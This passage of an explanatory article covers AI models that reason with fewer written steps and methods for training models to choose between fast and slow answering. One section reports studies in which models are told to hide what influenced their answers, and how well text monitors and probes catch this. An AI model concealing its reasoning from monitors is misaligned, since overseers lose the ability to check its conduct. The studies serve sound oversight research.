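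OpenAI's public position was not entirely clear. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), the company disputed The Information's report. It accepted that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but said this was unintended, and it denied that the model's thinking had moved into a hidden layer. These statements are compatible if Astra, like Ouro, loops some of its layers a few times and still does its longer reasoning in text.

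Pachocki promised more details of the design, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many layers Astra loops or how many times it loops them. Wang and colleagues still wrote in October that people had "speculated" about a looped design, and draganover wrote on December 5 that Astra "reportedly" has one. OpenAI's November study mentions the effect of design changes in general, but its summary doesn't connect them with Astra.

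Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the jump from 6 minutes to 40 came from looping. Pachocki argued in September that reasoning would become harder to monitor "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI's later finding about perplexity supports this, although the company has an obvious interest in the conclusion, and the same study found that design can matter too. The cleanest test would be to train a looped model and an unlooped one on the same data with the same amount of computation, then compare how well they answer without writing steps. Running Astra with fewer loops would take less computation but be less informative, because a network may work badly with fewer loops than it was trained with, as Ouro did with two.

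### Reasoning that people can't read

Apart from its effect on accuracy, written reasoning is useful because people and other programs can read it. They can find the step where a calculation went wrong, or notice that a model is planning something its user wouldn't want. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, calls this a unique but possibly fragile opportunity. The text is not a complete record, since models sometimes leave out what determined an answer. But when a task is too hard for a model to do internally, it has to do at least some of the work in the text. Fewer tasks will require this if models become able to do more without writing.

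A developer therefore has to weigh shorter and cheaper reasoning against the loss of a useful check. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki himself co-wrote the 2025 paper, which asked developers to consider how their decisions affect readability. Kahn reports that several critics worried less about Astra than that other companies might copy its method and take it further. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that requires long reasoning.

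Two studies from 2026 suggest that the drawback depends on more than whether a model uses latent reasoning. In October, Wang and colleagues tested whether looping makes written reasoning less informative. They gave models questions along with the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and had another model judge whether the written reasoning disclosed that the model had relied on the guess. Their score adjusts for questions that a model could have answered without the guess. Suppose a model gets 90% right with the guess and 60% without it. The guess then accounts for at least a third of the correct answers, (90 − 60) / 90. If the judge finds a disclosure in a quarter of all the correct answers given with the guess, the score is 0.25 / 0.33, or 75%.

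In the hardest version, the prompt also told the model to hide what had influenced it. Here are the scores for Ouro-1.4B on the three tasks where more loops made a clear difference.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, the scores for the written reasoning did not fall consistently. The drop on the logic task was large, but that task had only 50 questions, and the researchers kept only those where the guess helped at all three loop settings. Since the prompt asked for concealment, a lower score could also mean that the model got better at following instructions. Changes in accuracy don't explain the drop, because they barely correlated with changes in the score across the tasks.

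Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped models were generally harder to monitor. This is reassuring about looping itself, but the models also differed in their training, which could have hidden its effect. All the looped models were small, and the comparison did not include Astra.

Ferreira and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the reasoning steps are internal states rather than text. They added a hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think", and tested whether a monitor could tell when the hint had changed the model's answer. Some monitors read the model's text, some read a translation of its internal states into words, and some were small classifiers, called probes, that worked directly on the network's internal numbers.

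Probes that used the numbers the model computed in producing its answer were the most consistently good at detecting a copied hint, whether the model had written its steps, used internal ones or answered directly. On mathematics, monitors that used the written steps could do as well, because a model that had copied the hint often wrote calculations that didn't lead to the hinted answer. Monitors trained on translated internal states came close to that performance on mathematics but not on common-sense questions, where many lines of reasoning could support the same answer.

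So a model can keep its reasoning out of text and still leave traces that a monitor can detect. But a probe has to learn from examples of the behavior it's meant to find, and the researchers made sure they had plenty of examples by training their 1-billion-parameter models to rely on hints. A person reading a chain of thought, by contrast, can notice a problem that nobody thought to look for. A probe also requires access to the network's internal numbers, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their users.

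## How can a model be trained to choose between fast and slow answering?

Researchers can train a model to choose by having it answer the same questions in both modes and rewarding slow answers only where they improve accuracy enough to justify the extra tokens. On mathematics, such methods have often cut token use by a third or more with little loss of accuracy. But models tend to settle on one mode for all questions during training. Part of the reduction in tokens also comes from shorter reasoning rather than better choices between modes.

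### When thinking is worth the tokens

A model should think when the expected gain in accuracy is worth more than the added tokens:

p(slow) − p(fast) > c × [t(slow) − t(fast)]

Here p is the chance of a right answer in each mode, t is the number of tokens used, and c is the accuracy a user would give up to save one token.

Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions right in fast mode, using 200 tokens per question, and 96% right in slow mode, using 2,000. On hard questions, it gets 40% right in fast mode with 200 tokens and 80% right in slow mode with 8,000. If 1,000 tokens are worth one percentage point of accuracy, slow mode gains 1 point on easy questions but uses extra tokens equal to 1.8 points, so the model should answer fast. On hard questions, slow mode gains 40 points and uses extra tokens equal to 7.8, so the model should answer slowly.

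| How the model chooses | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 84.0% | 200 |
| Always slow | 92.8% | 3,200 |
| Fast on easy questions, slow on hard ones | 92.0% | 1,760 |
| The same, but wrong on a fifth of each group | 90.6% | 1,736 |
| Slow on a random 51% of questions | 88.5% | 1,736 |

Choosing perfectly between fast and slow answering uses 45% fewer tokens than always reasoning step by step, and lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. Reasoning through an easy question wastes 1,800 tokens, but answering a hard one fast halves the chance of getting it right.

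The last row is a useful standard for judging real methods. A model that picks its mode at random also performs somewhere between always fast and always slow, so a result in that range doesn't show that a model chooses well. To show that, the model has to beat a random mixture that uses the same number of tokens.

In most of the studies below, the fast mode skips the long thinking block but can still write a short worked solution, as in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. The fast mode often uses a few hundred tokens, compared with a few thousand for the slow mode.

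### Why models settle on one mode

Training that rewards only correct answers favors slow mode even on the easy questions above, because slow mode gets 96% of them right and fast mode gets 95%. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ADaPT*, taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model both modes and then trained it with this kind of reward. The model came to use slow mode for nearly everything, including easy questions.

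A penalty for length, by contrast, discourages thinking. In the example, if training subtracted six points per 1,000 tokens, thinking about a hard question would gain 40 points but lose 47, so the model would score best by never thinking. Even a smaller penalty can do harm if it applies to the whole reply. When a short and a long reply are both right, the short one scores higher, and training makes the long one less likely. Li and colleagues argue that this gradually weakens the model's ability to reason at length, which it still needs on hard problems.

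Models can also drift toward fast mode without an explicit length penalty. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaThinking-E*, trained a model to answer questions about images of documents. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several replies to each question and training favors those that score above the group's average. The model soon began answering every question without thinking. The researchers attribute this to how GRPO spreads the reward over a reply's tokens, which favors short replies. Thinking also improved accuracy only slightly on many of their questions, which may be why their model collapsed into fast mode while Li and colleagues' model collapsed into slow mode.

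Once a model favors one mode, it has trouble learning to use the other again, because it learns only from the replies it writes. If it starts a fast reply 1% of the time and writes 16 replies per question, about 85% of questions get no fast reply, so training can't compare fast and slow replies to those questions.

A model that picks its mode with its first token also has to estimate how hard a question is before working on it. The question's length may not help, since a long question may need only one subtraction and a short one may be tricky. Psychologists have similar trouble explaining how people decide when to deliberate.

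### An outside estimate of difficulty

One solution is to leave the model unchanged and add a small network to estimate how hard each question is. In *Beyond Speedup* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), this network's input is the key-value cache, the numbers that attention stores about earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache already exists once the model has read the question, so using it takes almost no extra computation. The network outputs a difficulty score from 0 to 100, and a program switches on thinking if the score is above a threshold.

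To train the network, the researchers had the model answer 7,500 questions in each mode and labeled them by the results.

| Result | Difficulty label | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast answer right and under 128 tokens | 0 | 286 |
| Fast answer right but longer | 25 | 3,467 |
| Only the slow answer right | 75 | 860 |
| Neither answer right | 100 | 2,887 |

These labels measure how difficult a question is, not how much thinking helps. Thinking helped on only 860 questions, but the 2,887 that the model failed in both modes have higher difficulty scores. Any threshold low enough to send the 860 to slow mode therefore also sends the 2,887, which the model has already failed once in that mode.

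Xing and colleagues tested the method on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with the model Qwen3-8B. Always answering fast scored 56.8% with 616 tokens, and always thinking scored 61.0% with 4,150. When the program decided once, at the start, it scored 60.4% with 3,963 tokens. Mixing fast and slow answers at random would be expected to score 60.8% with the same number of tokens. A second version checked the difficulty again while the model was writing and could switch modes partway. It scored 57.8% with 727 tokens, about a point better than a random mixture using as many tokens, which is a difference of four or five questions.

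With a DeepSeek model on GSM8K, the version that decided once had the same results as always answering fast, with 84.5% accuracy and 218 tokens. The researchers count this as a 49.5% saving. Answering fast made sense there because thinking raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, but a fixed rule to always answer fast would have done the same. The researchers also report the best of several settings for each benchmark, which tends to make the method look better than it is.

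The scores Xing and colleagues report are oddly low. *DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.0% on the same benchmark for Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family, and 96.2% for a 4-billion-parameter version trained to reason step by step. The test by Xing and colleagues may have cut replies short or failed to recognize correct answers, and either problem would distort the comparison between modes.

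### Training on incomplete reasoning

*Dualformer* (2024) trains a model for both fast and slow answering by randomly removing parts of the written reasoning from its training examples. The model learns to produce a solution after full reasoning, partial reasoning or none. The researchers experimented mainly on planning tasks, but also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on mathematics problems.

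A user can select the mode with one control word at the start, "plan" for a direct answer or "create" for reasoning first. Without the control word, the model chooses the mode. This training method avoids the collapse that reinforcement learning can cause, because the training data always contains both kinds of answer. But randomly removing reasoning from the training examples doesn't teach the model which problems need it. If reasoning is removed equally often from easy and hard problems, training gives the model little incentive to reason more about the hard ones.

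### Rewarding the choice of mode

Reinforcement learning can supply the missing information by comparing how the two modes do on each question. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, started with the aim of making the model skip thinking as often as possible without becoming less accurate. They turned this into a score for each reply:

score = correctness − original accuracy + δ if the reply skips thinking

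Correctness is 1 or 0, the original accuracy is the untrained model's average on that question, and δ is a fixed bonus. The method favors fast mode only when the fast accuracy plus δ is higher than both the slow accuracy and the original accuracy. With a δ of 0.05, the easy questions in the example go to fast mode, because 95% + 5% is higher than 96%. The hard ones go to slow mode, because 40% + 5% is lower than 80%.

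This is close to the decision rule, except that δ does not depend on how many tokens thinking takes. A question on which thinking adds four points goes to fast mode whether thinking takes 300 tokens or 8,000.

The researchers started with a model that always thought before answering, so on its own it would never have produced a fast reply to learn from. They forced half the replies in training to skip thinking and the other half to start thinking with a word such as "Alright". The model therefore kept producing both kinds of reply throughout training, even if one seemed worse at first.

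Researchers tested the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Replies became 51% shorter on GSM8K, 64% on MATH500 and 45% on AIME 2024, while accuracy rose by 4.1, 1.4 and 1.6 points respectively. The trained model beat the original on all three tests, whichever mode the original used. Some of this improvement could come from choosing the right mode for each question, since the two modes solve somewhat different questions. But the training also rewarded correct answers on 40,000 mathematics problems, so it probably improved the answers within each mode. To separate the two effects, researchers have to force the trained model into each mode and compare those results with its results when it selects the mode.

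Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, gave each mode its own opening token. They first trained a model on pairs of long and short answers to the same questions, so that it could write both. In reinforcement learning, a correct short answer then earned 1, a correct long answer earned 1 − γ, and a wrong answer of either kind earned −1. Working out the average reward shows when thinking pays:

p(fast) < (1 − γ/2) × p(slow)

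If γ is 0.5, the model should think when its fast accuracy is less than three-quarters of its slow accuracy. In the example, the cutoff is 72% for easy questions and 60% for hard ones, so the model again answers only the easy ones fast.

Besides the right reward, training needs to give suitable weight to the single token that sets the mode. Ordinary GRPO averages the training signal over all the tokens in a reply, so the mode token gets 1/201 of the signal in a reply with 200 further tokens and 1/8,001 in one with 8,000, about 40 times less. Fang and colleagues report that this can make the model start using only one mode early in training. They gave the mode token a fixed weight of 1/1,000 regardless of reply length, and averaged the signal for the other tokens separately.

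The table compares their 1.5-billion-parameter model with a model of the same size that always thinks.

| Test | Always thinking | Thinkless | Questions Thinkless answered slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.5%, 1,919 tokens | 84.2%, 624 tokens | 13% |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.8%, 3,029 tokens | 94.6%, 1,144 tokens | 26% |
| MATH-500 | 86.1%, 5,675 tokens | 81.8%, 2,555 tokens | 52% |
| AIME 2024 | 28.0%, 18,063 tokens | 27.3%, 7,099 tokens | 100% |

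Thinkless used step-by-step reasoning more often on harder tests, as it should. On AIME it used reasoning for every problem and still produced 61% fewer tokens, so the whole saving came from shorter reasoning. On MATH-500, where it gave a mix of long and short answers, its score fell by about four points. It still did better than a random choice between long and short answers, which scored 76.1% with 3,096 tokens.

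*Incentivizing Dual Process Thinking for Efficient Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also uses tokens that mark fast and slow thinking. Its method, ACPO, fine-tunes a model to use the tokens, then applies reinforcement learning with a reward that takes into account a token budget and a running estimate of each question's difficulty. With the budget, the incentive to be brief can vary with the question, unlike the fixed bonus in AdaptThink. The paper concludes that the method reduces redundant reasoning "without sacrificing too much accuracy".

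### Keeping the choice separate from the answer

In Thinkless, a correct long answer earns less reward than a correct short one, and this lower reward applies to all of the long answer's tokens. Li and colleagues designed ADaPT to avoid penalizing the reasoning itself. They point out that once the model has picked a mode with its first token, later tokens can affect whether the answer is correct but not which mode the model is in. The penalty for thinking should therefore apply only to the first token.

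For each question, ADaPT measures accuracy in both modes and gives the token that starts slow thinking this extra reward:

r = −{α[p(fast) − γ] + (1 − α)[p(fast) − p(slow)]}

The first part favors thinking when fast accuracy is below a target γ, and the second favors it when slow accuracy is higher than fast accuracy. All other tokens earn a reward only when the answer is correct. With α at 0.5 and γ at 0.8, the result is −0.07 for the easy questions in the example, which discourages thinking, and +0.4 for the hard ones, which encourages it.

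The formula has the same weakness as the difficulty labels of Xing and colleagues. A question that the model never gets right in either mode also gets +0.4, so ADaPT encourages thinking about it as strongly as about a question where thinking doubles the accuracy.

Like AdaptThink, ADaPT forces half the replies in training into each mode. But GRPO ignores some updates when a token's current probability is too far from the probability used to generate it. The forced first token often exceeded that limit, so the model stopped learning which mode to pick. Li and colleagues therefore used a looser limit for that token alone.

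They also forced the trained model into each mode, a test missing from AdaptThink's headline results. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter version. The "random mixture" column shows the expected score from mixing the two forced modes at random, using the same number of tokens as the model used when it chose the mode itself.

| Test | Forced fast | Forced slow | Own choice | Random mixture | Tokens saved against forced slow |
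|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 86.1% | 83.5% | 86.7% | 85.8% | 83% |
| ARC (school science) | 85.3% | 87.7% | 86.9% | 85.6% | 76% |
| GSM8K | 84.7% | 91.4% | 90.8% | 86.7% | 57% |
| MATH500 | 67.2% | 78.2% | 76.8% | 72.9% | 35% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 44.4% | 49.8% | 48.5% | 47.0% | 37% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 31.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 35% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.3% | 15.1% | 13.7% | 12.6% | 19% |

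On GSM8K and MATH500, the model's choices beat a random mix of fast and slow answers by about four points. This is good evidence that a model can learn to choose, because it was telling questions apart within each test and not just recognizing which test they came from. On the Olympiad problems, its choices were no better than chance. Good judgment mattered most there, because thinking gained 8.5 points but used over 2,000 extra tokens.

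Averaged over all seven tests, ADaPT scored 62.7% with 1,031 tokens, while the model that Li and colleagues trained only for correctness scored 63.3% with 1,540. When forced to think, ADaPT scored 63.7%, so learning a fast mode hadn't damaged its slow one. Users can also adjust the balance between accuracy and token use after training by changing how probable the slow token has to be before the model uses it.

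### Answering first, then deciding

A model can try a fast answer and check it, so that it doesn't have to decide in advance whether a question needs a slow one. Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Thinker*, trained models to do this in stages. The model first answers within 1,000 tokens. It then has up to 6,000 tokens to check whether the answer is right. If it judges the answer wrong, it gets another 6,000 tokens to find a better one. During training, it also writes a short summary of each successful slow solution, which is meant to improve its later fast answers.

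Each stage has its own reward, so a good slow answer doesn't earn credit for a bad fast one. In the checking stage, a model could settle on always saying yes or always saying no to the fast answer. If a quarter of the fast answers are right, always saying no would be correct 75% of the time. In that case, Chung and colleagues therefore give 0.75 for correctly accepting an answer and 0.25 for correctly rejecting one. Always saying yes then earns 0.25 × 0.75 on average, the same as always saying no (0.75 × 0.25), so the model can do better only by telling right answers from wrong ones.

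The researchers compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same 129,000 mathematics questions, using two 1.5-billion-parameter models. For a Qwen model, average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 27.9% with this method and 24.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning. For a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the averages were 49.8% and 45.9%. About a third of the second model's gain came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it scored 36.1% with this method and 25.7%, close to guessing, with ordinary reinforcement learning.

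The summaries made the fast answers more accurate, but not the final ones. Without them, the Qwen model's fast accuracy fell from 26.8% to 24.8%, while its final accuracy stayed at 27.8%.

The method didn't save tokens. Its replies were generally longer than the ordinary model's, mainly because the model kept rechecking the same answer. In the invented example, suppose the check sends exactly the hard questions to slow mode. Each question then uses 200 tokens for the fast answer, plus the check, and slow answers add an average of 1,600 per question. If the check takes more than 1,400 tokens, always thinking uses fewer tokens. Answering first makes it easier to judge whether to think, but it saves tokens only if checking is much shorter than solving.

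### Adjusting the reasoning as it goes

Steering changes a model's internal numbers while it writes. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* compares these numbers across pairs of fast and slow thinking. It then extracts one direction for each layer using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most. Shifting a layer's numbers along its direction makes the model think faster or slower.

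Tu and colleagues report results for this method on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On MATH-500, steering shortened the average response from 3,955 tokens to 2,818 and reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 90.0%. On GSM8K, it reduced token use by 61%, but accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points, even though the problems are easier. Steering only controls speed, so something else has to decide when to use it.

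DyCon, a method by Tu and colleagues, chooses between fast and slow answering again at every step. The researchers first asked models to rate the difficulty of hard MATH-500 problems after each step of reasoning, from "almost solved" to "missing key insight". The ratings generally fell as the models worked, so a single judgment at the start can soon be out of date.

DyCon estimates difficulty without asking the model. It recorded the model's internal numbers at each paragraph break on 600 mathematics problems, along with how much reasoning was still to come, and found that a linear formula could predict the remaining reasoning from those numbers quite well. While the model writes, DyCon uses this prediction as a measure of difficulty, d, between 0 and 1, and lowers the scores of words that signal more reflection, such as "wait". If such a word's score is m above the average, the reduction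 is (1 − d)m when d is low and (1 − d)√m when d is high. For an m of 9, the reduction is 7.2 at a difficulty of 0.2 but only 0.6 at a difficulty of 0.8.

With the same 7-billion-parameter model, DyCon kept MATH-500 accuracy at 92.0% and used 19% fewer tokens. On AIME 2024, it solved 53.3% of problems, while the unsteered model solved 50.0% and a version with a constant reduction solved only 33.3%. The constant version used 29% fewer tokens than DyCon, so part of the gap between them came from shorter reasoning overall. Still, its large drop below the unsteered model shows that discouraging reflection equally on every problem can hurt accuracy.

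DyCon's measure of difficulty is flawed because it equates the amount a model is about to write with the amount it needs to write. If a model habitually solves 2 + 3 a dozen times, DyCon would rate the sum as hard. Tu and colleagues tried removing examples with redundant reasoning before fitting the formula, but this made the method work worse.

Dai, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoThink*, object to choosing a mode at all, because one wrong judgment at the start can ruin the answer. They have a model divide its reasoning into steps and delete any step that reaches the same conclusion as the one before. They then train the model on 100 of these shortened solutions and repeat the process until it shortens the reasoning little further. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, this cut average token use on MATH-500 from 3,171 to 1,861, with accuracy almost unchanged at 80.2%. This 41% reduction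 involved no choice of mode, so a study of mode choice that reports only total tokens may be measuring the removal of repetition.

### Beyond mathematics

Most of these methods were developed on mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers, but several have worked on other subjects. ADaPT was trained partly on CSQA questions, on which its slow mode was less accurate than its fast one, and it learned to answer nearly all of them briefly. Its choices between modes also beat a random mixture of the two by between one and two points on ARC and MMLU-Pro, which were not part of its training.

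Tu and colleagues tested DyCon with four models on science, common sense, trivia and programming, although they had fitted its difficulty formula only to mathematics. It reduced token use in all 20 comparisons, by 1% to 52%. Accuracy fell in only two, both in programming, by at most one point. DyCon adjusts how long a model thinks but never switches thinking off, so these results concern the length of slow answers more than the choice between fast and slow answering.

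Wang and colleagues dealt with the collapse on questions about documents by tying the mode token's reward to its entropy, which measures how evenly the model's probability is split between the two modes. A 50–50 split has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 split about 0.47. Early in training, the method rewards high entropy so that the model tries both modes. Later it rewards low entropy so that the model commits to one mode for each question. When the researchers rewarded low entropy from the start, the model always answered without thinking.

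The finished 7-billion-parameter model reasoned step by step on 24% of questions in ChartQA, a test of reading charts, and 62% in OCR-Reasoning, a harder test of reasoning about text in images. On OCR-Reasoning, it scored 26.5% when it chose whether to reason, compared with 21.7% when forced to answer directly and 26.1% when forced to reason. On DocVQA, where most answers can be read straight off a document, forced reasoning lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 95.1%, but accuracy stayed at 96.3% when the model chose.

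Wang and colleagues' method contains human assumptions about when to think, although they present it as free of them. It steers the model toward thinking when both modes do badly on a question, and toward answering directly when both do reasonably well. The second rule is a sensible way to save tokens, but the first again assumes that a question is worth thinking about because it is hard.

In *Learning When to Think*, Lin, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on questions with images, using only answers collected beforehand. The fast answers came from one 8-billion-parameter model and the slow answers from another, and the new model was trained to imitate the best of both. Answers scored higher for being correct and lower for being long. Because 70% of the collected answers were fast, the researchers gave slow answers 2.3 times as much weight to balance the two.

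On three tests that weren't part of the training, covering visual mathematics and college-level exams in many subjects, the model answered slowly 24.1% of the time. On the exams, it scored 58.1% and used an average of 386 words, while the model that had supplied the slow answers scored 37.7% and used 3,082. On a set of school science questions, another version scored 96.7% with 20 words, compared with 95.4% and 288 words.

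Without the extra weight, the share of slow answers fell to 0.13%, and the score on one visual mathematics test dropped from 60.6% to 26.0%. According to the theory behind the method, reducing the weight of slow answers by a factor of 2.3 should reduce their share by at most that factor, to no less than about 10%. So something else in the training must have amplified the imbalance, and the same could happen with other data.

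The models in these studies are small. Those trained by reinforcement learning had at most 8 billion parameters, and the largest that Tu and colleagues steered had 32 billion. A larger model may be better at judging which questions need step-by-step reasoning, but the choice may matter less if its fast answers are already good. The tests also consist almost entirely of questions with one correct answer. Training a model to recognize when thinking helps requires measuring how well it answers in each mode, which is much harder for a letter, a summary or advice.

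## How well do today's models judge when to think?

Leading models think less about easy questions than about hard ones, but in tests from 2025 they still thought too long about many simple ones. OpenAI introduced automatic switching between fast and slow answering in ChatGPT in August 2025 and has since returned most of the choice to users. Anthropic lets its Claude models decide how much to think, within a limit that a developer sets.

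### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 as a system with a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a *router* that picked between them for each message. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router chose based on the request's type and complexity, whether it needed tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard".

According to OpenAI's description, reproduced by the research firm SemiAnalysis, the router learned from records of when people switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. People who notice that a fast answer is bad may switch to the reasoning model, and the router can learn from that, but people who believe a wrong answer have no reason to switch. Measuring correctness helps only with questions that have a known answer.

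Fortune (2025) reports that developers complained of worse performance after GPT-5 launched, and that many people blamed the router. Some users found it opaque and unreliable, according to The Decoder, and some suspected OpenAI of using it to send expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI added Auto, Fast and Thinking modes so that people could overrule the router, and raised the limit on reasoning requests to 3,000 messages a week. TechRadar's *You can now toggle GPT-5’s thinking time for faster or smarter answers* describes a setting that OpenAI added because other users found the reasoning model too slow.

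GPT-5's router got more people to use reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the share of free users who used reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7%, and of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. These figures suggest that few people turn on reasoning when they have to do it themselves, although free users also had less access to reasoning models before GPT-5. The figures don't show whether the router picked the right questions for reasoning.

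OpenAI then withdrew the feature in stages. On December 11, 2025, it removed automatic switching for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes this to saving money, while The Decoder emphasizes that people expect faster to mean better. On September 14, 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, it also ended automatic switching from Instant, the fast setting, for Plus and Pro subscribers. The notice gives no reason. A router that chose well could still have been too slow or too expensive for OpenAI, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that the router chose badly.

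ChatGPT still switches automatically in some cases. In Business accounts, it can add reasoning while Instant is selected unless the user changes a setting, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. In Enterprise and Edu accounts, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, Instant no longer switches to a higher thinking level unless the organization has set up special routing for medical questions. On the Plus and Pro plans, ChatGPT can also still switch for safety reasons.

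A better fast mode can make switching unnecessary, as an earlier kind of safety routing shows. In 2025 OpenAI began using reasoning models to answer messages that showed signs of acute distress. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant that October and found that this fast model now handled such messages as well as the reasoning model did. The router then began sending them to the fast model, which could respond sooner.

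### Switches and effort levels

Qwen3, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025, is a *hybrid model*, a single model that can answer in either fast or slow mode. A few months later the team began releasing separate fast and slow versions, saying that training them separately would give better quality. The more recent Qwen3.6-27B again supports both modes.

OpenAI moved in the other direction in August 2026, when it replaced separate models for instant answers and deeper reasoning with a single one, GPT-5.6 Sol, on its Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says that moving to a higher effort should feel like giving the model more time, not like talking to a different model. Subscribers set the effort with a slider, and free users can press a Think button for harder questions. As of December 2026, the options in ChatGPT are Instant, Medium, High, Extra High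 and Pro, depending on the plan, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. An October version of the same document says that asking Instant to "think harder" doesn't move Plus and Pro subscribers to another level.

Developers have a similar range of settings. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) counts five or six for each of the three sizes of GPT-5.6. The Ultra setting uses about as much effort as Max but speeds up the work by dividing it among four subagents, copies of the model that work in parallel, rather than by lengthening a single chain of thought.

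The amount of thinking a model does at a given setting can change even if the setting's name stays the same. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced thinking time at the Standard and Light settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also reduced the Extended setting by mistake and didn't restore it until February 4. OpenAI also warns that thinking times aren't comparable between models, so "high" on one model may mean less thinking than "medium" on another.

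### What the user chooses and what the model chooses

An effort level can set how many tokens the model should use for a given gain in accuracy, rather than a fixed amount of thinking. The model then uses that rate to decide how long to think about each question.

OpenAI has revealed little about how it trained the levels. According to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, it disclosed few details about training GPT-5.2, which has five levels for developers. But the length penalties in published research suggest one way to train them. During reinforcement learning, a developer can put the level in the prompt and subtract more from the reward for each token when the level is low. The model then learns to write short replies when the level is low and long ones when it is high, except where length makes no difference to the result.

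In the earlier invented example, thinking gained 1 point for 1,800 extra tokens on easy questions and 40 points for 7,800 on hard ones. Here are the best choices at three possible penalties.

| Level | Penalty per 1,000 tokens | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 points | Fast | Fast |
| Medium | 1 point | Fast | Slow |
| High | 0.5 points | Slow | Slow |

The user chooses the level, and the model makes the choices within it. The model has to tell easy questions from hard ones only at the medium level. At the other two, it could follow a fixed rule and always be right.

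The choice of effort level can greatly affect cost. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, GPT-5.2 Pro at high effort solved 54.2% at $15.72 per puzzle, while GPT-5.2 Thinking at its highest effort solved 52.9% at under $2 per puzzle. Pro cost more than seven times as much for a gain of 1.3 percentage points, although these are different versions of the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of effort.

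### Claude's adaptive thinking

Anthropic leaves more of the decision to the model. Its earlier method, extended thinking, required a developer to set a budget of thinking tokens. With adaptive thinking, Claude decides on each request whether to think and for how long. It can also think again between tool uses during a long task. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a simple factual question may get no thinking, while a difficult programming bug gets more.

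The developer still sets one of five effort levels. On simple tasks, Claude skips thinking at low effort and may skip it at medium. It almost always thinks at high, the default, and always thinks at the two levels above. Its ability to choose between fast and slow mode therefore matters mainly at the two lowest levels. At the default, it mostly decides how long to think.

Developers' control over thinking varies among Claude models. According to *【Day 15】Adaptive Thinking 是什麼？* (Chill 77, 2026), a Chinese-language guide based on Anthropic's documentation, developers can't turn adaptive thinking off in Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. They can turn it off in Claude Opus 5, but only at high effort or below. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, supports only the fixed-budget method.

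Instructions can also change whether a model thinks before answering. A developer can add "Answer directly without deliberating" to a routine message, or tell Claude to think hard about a message that asks for a plan. Anthropic warns that the effect can depend on exact wording, and that telling Claude to think less may lower quality on tasks that need reasoning. It recommends lowering the effort level first, and comparing quality, token use and delay on real requests before relying on an instruction.

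Changing the effort level during a conversation makes the model process the earlier messages again. Anthropic's software stores the computation from those messages for reuse, but it also writes the effort level into the prompt, so a new level makes the stored computation unusable. Anthropic therefore advises developers to keep one level throughout and use instructions to adjust individual messages. This is a practical reason to let the model choose how much to think, because it can vary its thinking between messages without losing the stored computation.

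Users have also complained that Claude thinks too little. *Claude Adaptive Thinking & Effort Control*, a guide with no named author, reports that Anthropic lowered the default effort in March 2026 and that this measurably worsened results across thousands of real sessions. The guide's anonymity makes this weak evidence. Even if the report is right, it mainly concerns the default, because lowering the effort would reduce quality on some tasks even if Claude judged perfectly which questions were worth thinking about at each level.

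### Testing for too much and too little

Testing whether a model judges well when to think requires both questions on which thinking is wasteful and questions on which it is necessary. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds in a single benchmark and tests 33 models.

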